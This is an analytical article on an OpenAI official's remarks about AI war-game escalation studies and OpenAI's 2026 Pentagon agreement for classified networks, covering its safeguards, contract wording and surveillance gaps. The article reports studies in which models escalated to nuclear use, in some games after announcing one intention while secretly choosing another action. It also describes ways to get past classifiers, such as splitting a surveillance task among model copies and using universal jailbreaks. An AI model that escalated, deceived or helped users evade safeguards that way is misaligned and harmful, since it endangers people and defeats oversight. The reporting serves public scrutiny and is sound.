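The laboratories are also an unusually easy place to adopt AI. Mulligan said that OpenAI chose them because "they were ready", and they had their own supercomputer and scientists able to check a model's answers against physics. Success there shows that the government can move quickly in good conditions, but it is weaker evidence that a hospital system or a personnel office could do the same.

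### The war games

Mulligan brought up the laboratories after Emma Belcher, president of Ploughshares, a foundation that works to reduce nuclear threats, asked about studies in which war games that relied on AI escalated to nuclear use. Mulligan replied that OpenAI had hosted a war game at Aspen before the forum and "it didn't lead to that outcome". She said she was not familiar with the studies, and moved on to Venado.

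Belcher had not named any studies, so Mulligan may have known some of them by another description. Her answer was still weak, because one game cannot show how often something happens and she did not explain what part AI had played in it. The best-known study, which tested OpenAI's own models, came out in January 2024, just before she joined the company.

In that study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of the same model run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each day the copies chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. All five models tested showed some escalation, often in sudden jumps. Nuclear attacks were rare in four of the models. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched one, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so in about 0.2% of their actions. The fifth, a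 version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, did so in about 7%. Belcher's summary therefore overstated the study's findings.

*Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared models with human experts in a game about a conflict between the United States and China. The two groups agreed on about half of 21 possible actions, and the models could be more aggressive, depending partly on how the researchers set up the simulation. A month after the Aspen panel, *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reported that two simple changes, which needed little expertise, reduced escalation in a game much like Rivera's, although the researchers tried them on only one small model.

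The problem persists in newer models. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders in 21 nuclear crises. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of its games, Gemini in 79% and Claude in 86%. All-out nuclear war was rare, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. No model made a concession, even when it was losing.

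OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rarely crossed the nuclear threshold in war games without a deadline, but crossed it in every game that had one. A single game without a deadline could easily have made the model look safe.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) got milder results from a simpler test. They gave eight models, again including GPT-5.2, multiple-choice questions about what a country should do in 76 crisis scenarios. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of answers, but threatening to use them in 8% to 22%. The results probably differ from Payne's because his models had to beat an opponent over many turns, while these only had to give advice once. More troublingly, when the researchers put the same crisis question to a model five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases.

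None of these experiments shows that an agency would become more warlike if its staff used AI. In most of them the models acted without human supervision, and Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. But seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said humans will keep control of nuclear decisions, so a model is more likely to influence a crisis through advice than by acting on its own. Rivera and colleagues warned that officials could come to follow such advice with little thought. Keeping AI out of warfighting would not remove that risk if the same officials rely on it for intelligence analysis, where Mulligan wants to start.

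### The risk of carrying on as before

At Aspen, Mulligan said that when people ask her what the biggest risk from AI is, which they often do, her answer is "always the same": continuing to do things as they have always been done. She answered similarly at UCLA Law when asked what kept her up at night, naming skeptics who see no need to change how they work. She gave the three dangers instead in her Oxford talk, which took place between those two events. Cherwell's report of that talk is only a summary, and she could worry about both, but her answer did vary, and the one she gave the American audiences favored adoption.

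If a model could help doctors treat brain injuries, patients lose out every year that the military waits to use it. An agency that adopts AI too quickly for its accounting can usually correct the errors later, so a strong preference for speed makes sense there. In a nuclear crisis, however, officials may have no chance to correct a mistake. Mulligan's own advice to begin with health care and leave warfighting until later reflects this difference, but treating inertia as the biggest risk everywhere ignores it. She did not say at Aspen what test results would justify changing that advice, or who should judge them.

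## Her defense of OpenAI's 2026 agreement with the Pentagon

Seven months after advising the Pentagon not to start with warfighting, Mulligan defended an agreement that put OpenAI's models on the military's classified networks. She had been a key figure in the talks, according to Understanding AI's *The Pentagon’s bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained*. She argued mainly that the way a company supplies a model protects against misuse better than the wording of a contract does.

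### Anthropic's refusal and OpenAI's agreement

Anthropic provided AI for the Pentagon's classified networks before OpenAI did, through a partnership with the software company Palantir. By early 2026 the Pentagon wanted its AI suppliers to allow their products to be used for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On Tuesday 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to drop them by Friday. Otherwise Hegseth would declare the company a supply-chain risk, which could stop other government contractors from using its products.

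Anthropic and the Pentagon came close to agreeing. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* cites a New York Times account in which Anthropic was willing to let the NSA use its models on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). In return, Anthropic wanted a binding promise that the Pentagon would not use the models on commercial data about Americans, such as location and web-browsing records. Emil Michael, the under secretary leading the talks, said Anthropic's terms would have stopped the department from using any public database.

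Michael had called Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on Wednesday, and within a day they had a rough framework. OpenAI says it wanted to calm the dispute, and it did ask the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms. But having a second supplier ready gave the Pentagon less reason to compromise with Anthropic.

On Friday afternoon, Altman told an OpenAI staff meeting that a deal was emerging. Mulligan and Sasha Baker, the policy head, also spoke. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon*, reported that one of the two blamed the breakdown on Amodei, who had offended the department's leaders, partly through his blog posts. Company leaders also said that foreign surveillance had been their hardest question. President Trump had just ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. According to a timeline by the blogger thezvi, in *Secretary of War Tweets That Anthropic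 is Now a Supply Chain Risk*, Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk at 5:14 p.m., and OpenAI announced its agreement at 9:56 p.m.

Contract records obtained by Biddle show that the February agreement was the latest version of OpenAI's June 2025 prototype contract, not a separate deal. Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) shows that the prototype contract had a ceiling of $200 million. According to Poulson, the Pentagon had committed only $2 million under it. That is too little to support the theory that OpenAI signed for the immediate money, although access to classified networks could be worth much more later.

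The backlash began that weekend. Many OpenAI employees had already signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, and one of them, the alignment researcher Leo Gao, publicly called the extra restrictions "window dressing". Anthropic's Claude overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's App Store. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Mulligan helped Altman answer questions on X on Saturday night, when he admitted that the deal "was definitely rushed".

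### Why she put deployment architecture first

In a LinkedIn post, Mulligan argued that deployment architecture, the technical setup through which a customer accesses a model, matters more than contract language. She made the same case on X, writing that "usage policies, on their own, are not a guarantee of anything." She said Anthropic had to rely on usage policies because its classified models ran with some of their usual safeguards reduced or removed. OpenAI would instead combine technical safeguards, limits on where the model runs, and its own experts. She said this gave the deal more guardrails than any earlier classified agreement, including Anthropic's.

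Her reasoning has some force, because a customer can break a promise in secret, especially on a classified network, but cannot easily use a model that it does not have or that refuses the task. Her reasoning also counts against OpenAI's usage policies, which customers could break in secret too and which had been the company's main published limit on military customers since January 2024.

In OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the administration's name for the Defense Department, the company describes the arrangement. In practice a request would go through these steps:

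1. A user on a classified network sends a prompt to a model running in the cloud, not on a drone or other device in the field.
2. Classifiers, programs that sort prompts, check it and refuse any that seem to cross a red line.
3. The model may also refuse, if OpenAI has trained it to.
4. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the users, while cleared safety researchers help improve the safeguards.

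OpenAI can also end the contract if the government breaks its terms.

**Cloud-only access** stops the Pentagon from installing the model in a weapon that must work without a connection. Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, doubted that such use was ever likely. He explained in Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* that autonomous drones are attractive mainly because they keep working when an enemy jams their signals, which requires a model on board. A large general-purpose model is also badly suited to steering a drone.

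So this safeguard works best against something the Pentagon had little reason to try. *All Lawful Use*, a guest post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, pointed out that a model in the cloud could still steer a weapon remotely, as a human pilot does. It could also suggest targets to an officer, a use that Barak thought might come eventually and would need extensive testing.

Cloud-only access does nothing to prevent surveillance, because a cloud model can analyze location records or messages. OpenAI seems to recognize this, because it lists cloud deployment among the reasons the Pentagon cannot use its models for autonomous weapons but omits it from the equivalent answer about mass surveillance.

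Classifiers and refusals are the main technical protection there. They could stop an analyst who openly asks for profiles of thousands of Americans. They would work less well if an agency divided the job among many copies of the model, because each copy might see too little to recognize the program, as Understanding AI noted. Barak himself raised the similar problem that a model told to audit a taxpayer may be unable to tell that an official chose that person for political reasons.

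Barak answered that mass surveillance requires so many requests that an imperfect safeguard can prevent it. That would be true if the system caught a random share of forbidden requests, but not if users found a wording that always worked. Transformer cites research in which the UK's AI Security Institute found such universal jailbreaks for every system it tested.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI may block a lawful request. Altman told staff that the government would not force a model to do a task it refused. But Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert quoted by Transformer, asked which provision would prevail if the safeguards blocked a use that the contract allowed, and found no answer in the published text. Mulligan's National Security Institute panel was about this kind of conflict between developers' guardrails and the government's authority over systems it has deployed.

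The Pentagon's request for models with "minimal refusal rates" makes Tillipman's question more pressing. OpenAI told Biddle that it had rejected the phrase and that the signed contract did not contain it. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document containing the phrase was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. The 27 February version has a section under the same heading, but the government blacked out its text.

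Cleared engineers could notice a pattern that no single copy of the model would detect. But they would be few in a department with more than two million service members, and an engineer who exposed a classified program could face prosecution. They are also not ideally placed to police commanders, because their job also includes making the system useful to those commanders. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) found that the February amendment allows OpenAI to send engineers to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, to help staff use the system.

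The same amendment contains a section called "System Oversight", which is also fully blacked out. The Intercept found no similar section in the Google and xAI documents it received, which might support Mulligan's claim to have won unusual protections. But the government had not yet released those companies' agreements for classified networks, so the comparison is incomplete.

### The published contract text

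Architecture protects least against surveillance, so the public depends more on the contract's wording there than Mulligan's argument suggests. The two paragraphs of the contract that OpenAI published on 28 February first allow the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes", then set limits that are narrower than the red lines OpenAI announced.

| Red line | Published wording, 28 February | What it could still allow |
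|---|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons’ private information" | Monitoring under some constraint, or of purchased data |
| No directing autonomous weapons | None where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" | Autonomous weapons where no rule requires human control |
| No high-stakes automated decisions | None that "require approval by a human decisionmaker under the same authorities" | Decisions for which no rule requires approval |

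Altman defended the Pentagon's phrase on democratic grounds. He was surprised that critics trusted unelected technology executives more than officials who answer to Congress and the voters. This is a serious argument, because a company that vetoed lawful policies would have a lot of power. Amodei replies that the law has not caught up with AI. A use may be lawful only because Congress never imagined that a machine could read everyone's records at once.

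Mulligan said OpenAI had accepted the phrase but required the Pentagon to name the relevant laws in the contract, which would protect against later changes. Lawyers partly supported her. Charles Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI wrote on X that the text seemed to hold the Pentagon to existing interpretations of surveillance law, but that the department could change its own weapons policies at any time. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology also saw nothing in the published text to prevent such changes (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*).

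Mulligan said OpenAI intended "lawful" to mean lawful at the time of signing, an interpretation that a national security lawyer consulted for Astral Codex Ten considered highly unusual. Her best evidence is that the contract cites the 25 January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, but the contract's opening permission has no such date. Even if the contract does hold the Pentagon to that version, the directive does not ban autonomous weapons. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the Pentagon decides what is appropriate.

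Mike Masnick, founder of the blog Techdirt, pointed out that Executive Order 12333, one of the authorities cited as a safeguard, lets intelligence agencies collect communications abroad, including those of Americans that they pick up incidentally. He concluded that the agreement "absolutely does allow for domestic surveillance". The text alone does not prove this, since OpenAI might block such uses technically, but he is right that complying with the order does not rule them out.

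Mulligan responded to this concern by saying that the contract did not cover intelligence work under Title 50, the part of US law that governs most of what the NSA and CIA do. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, relayed her response on social media, and Mulligan also told Transformer that the NSA's Title 50 work was excluded. If so, the exclusion matters, but the Defense Intelligence Agency does some of its work under Title 10, the law for the military, so it could analyze purchased data about Americans without relying on Title 50. Jain said the exclusion would narrow the system's use but "doesn't solve the problem".

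Mulligan's weakest answers were about the government's purchases of commercial data. Asked on X whether the Pentagon could analyze such data at scale, she replied that it "has no legal authority to do this". But the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency had told Congress in 2021 that it bought Americans' phone location data and did not believe it needed a warrant. Her mistake is surprising because she had handled the Snowden disclosures and helped write the surveillance limits that followed. She also conceded that OpenAI could not "protect against a government agency buying commercially available datasets", but said that the contract prohibited mass domestic surveillance. She did not respond when Transformer asked where the contract said this.

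### The terms added in March

On Monday 2 March, OpenAI announced new wording for the agreement. Axios' *Scoop* reported that Altman had asked Michael for the change, and that the two sides had not yet formally signed it. The new wording bans intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon accepted that this covers deliberate tracking through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a further agreement. Altman told employees that the original announcement had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

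The new contract language was an improvement. It addressed the commercial data that Anthropic had refused to leave unprotected, a gap that Mulligan's answers had left open. The change also weakens her argument that architecture matters more than contract language, because OpenAI dealt with the most serious objection by changing the contract within days of her defense.

Critics also doubted the new wording. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) cited James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, who told the Senate in 2013 that the NSA did "not wittingly" collect data on millions of Americans, shortly before Snowden showed that it did. The word "intentionally" in the new text could leave a similar loophole. Brad Carson, a former Army general counsel who co-founded a political group partly funded by Anthropic, doubted that the Pentagon would count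 compiling dossiers from databases as "surveillance". EFF, the digital rights group, had already called terms like "unconstrained" in the original text "weasel words".

Outsiders could not settle these questions because OpenAI had not released the full contract. The company said government rules prevented it from publishing a contract for a classified system. Mulligan had promised a "clear and more comprehensive explanation" of the terms, but on 3 March she told a critic on X that she did not think she had to show them the contract's wording. She also said that, given the right safeguards, she would want to work with the NSA. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department national security lawyer, said that only releasing the contract could clarify the matter.

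Secrecy is also a problem for the architecture argument. Mulligan asked people to rely on safeguards more than words, but outsiders cannot test what a classified system refuses to do, whereas they can at least analyze published words. OpenAI also released little about how its safeguards would work.

### A dispute over conditions

Anthropic was already working with security agencies, so Mulligan's general case for doing so does not rebut its position. It had signed a Pentagon contract in 2025, also worth up to $200 million, for prototypes whose uses included warfighting. The Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command used Anthropic's models during the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets, even after Hegseth's ban. Anthropic lost its place at the Pentagon because it wanted two conditions in writing. A federal judge overturned the company's supply-chain designation in August.

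Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of OpenAI's robotics team, resigned over the agreement in March. She too accepted that "AI has an important role in national security", according to NPR's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026), but she objected that OpenAI had announced the deal before defining its guardrails. She wrote that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". Altman largely conceded her point about process when he admitted that the company had rushed.

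Barak was in some ways more reluctant than either. He defended the agreement but wrote that he would prefer AI companies to focus on science, health care and education first, and that if one had to work on weapons or spying, he would rather it were another company. He thought the agreement should be judged by the safeguards OpenAI went on to build, not by the contract. Mulligan's view was similar, but she was already claiming that the deal had more guardrails than Anthropic's, while Barak said it was too soon to declare victory.

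### The principles of July 2026

Four months later, OpenAI did some of the deliberating that Kalinowski had wanted. It published its National Security Principles on 8 July, after listening sessions with staff and advice from David Kris, an outside national security expert. OpenAI said the principles applied to its existing Pentagon work and were consistent with the red lines.

The principles rule out four things:

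- mass domestic surveillance, including using AI to retaliate against people for exercising their rights;
- high-stakes decisions about a person's rights, liberty or safety without appropriate human judgment;
- the use of force without such judgment;
- evading the law or official oversight, which includes helping to commit war crimes.

OpenAI does not categorically exclude intelligence operations, offensive military operations or help with targeting, though targeting systems require "heightened scrutiny". Its ban on surveillance protects everyone within a government's jurisdiction, not only citizens, but does not extend to people abroad. The ban applies to "unauthorized or unconstrained" monitoring, which keeps an adjective that critics attacked in February.

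The principles are looser on weapons than the February red line, which ruled out directing autonomous weapons altogether. Under the July text, human judgment "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action", provided that people make informed decisions about the type of target, the area, the duration and other limits. A weapon that picked its own targets within those limits could therefore be allowed. The Pentagon agreement can still be stricter, and OpenAI's spokesman repeated the original red lines in September, but another customer might get the looser rule.

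The principles also do not make cloud-only access a general requirement. They call for layers of protection, with contractual restrictions as the first example, and mention classifiers and audit logs for riskier uses. This position is more balanced than Mulligan's in February, when she ranked architecture above contract language.

OpenAI leaves decisions about using force and intruding on privacy to governments that answer to their publics and follow the law. It supports legislation on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but does not specify what Congress should forbid. The day after his talks with the Pentagon collapsed, Amodei had also said that setting such limits was ultimately Congress's job.

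In February OpenAI promised that its architecture would let it "independently verify" that nobody crossed the red lines. In the July principles, it accepted that its visibility "may appropriately be limited" in highly sensitive environments, and a classified military network is one of the places where this is most likely. In August it added that it does not and should not oversee the government.
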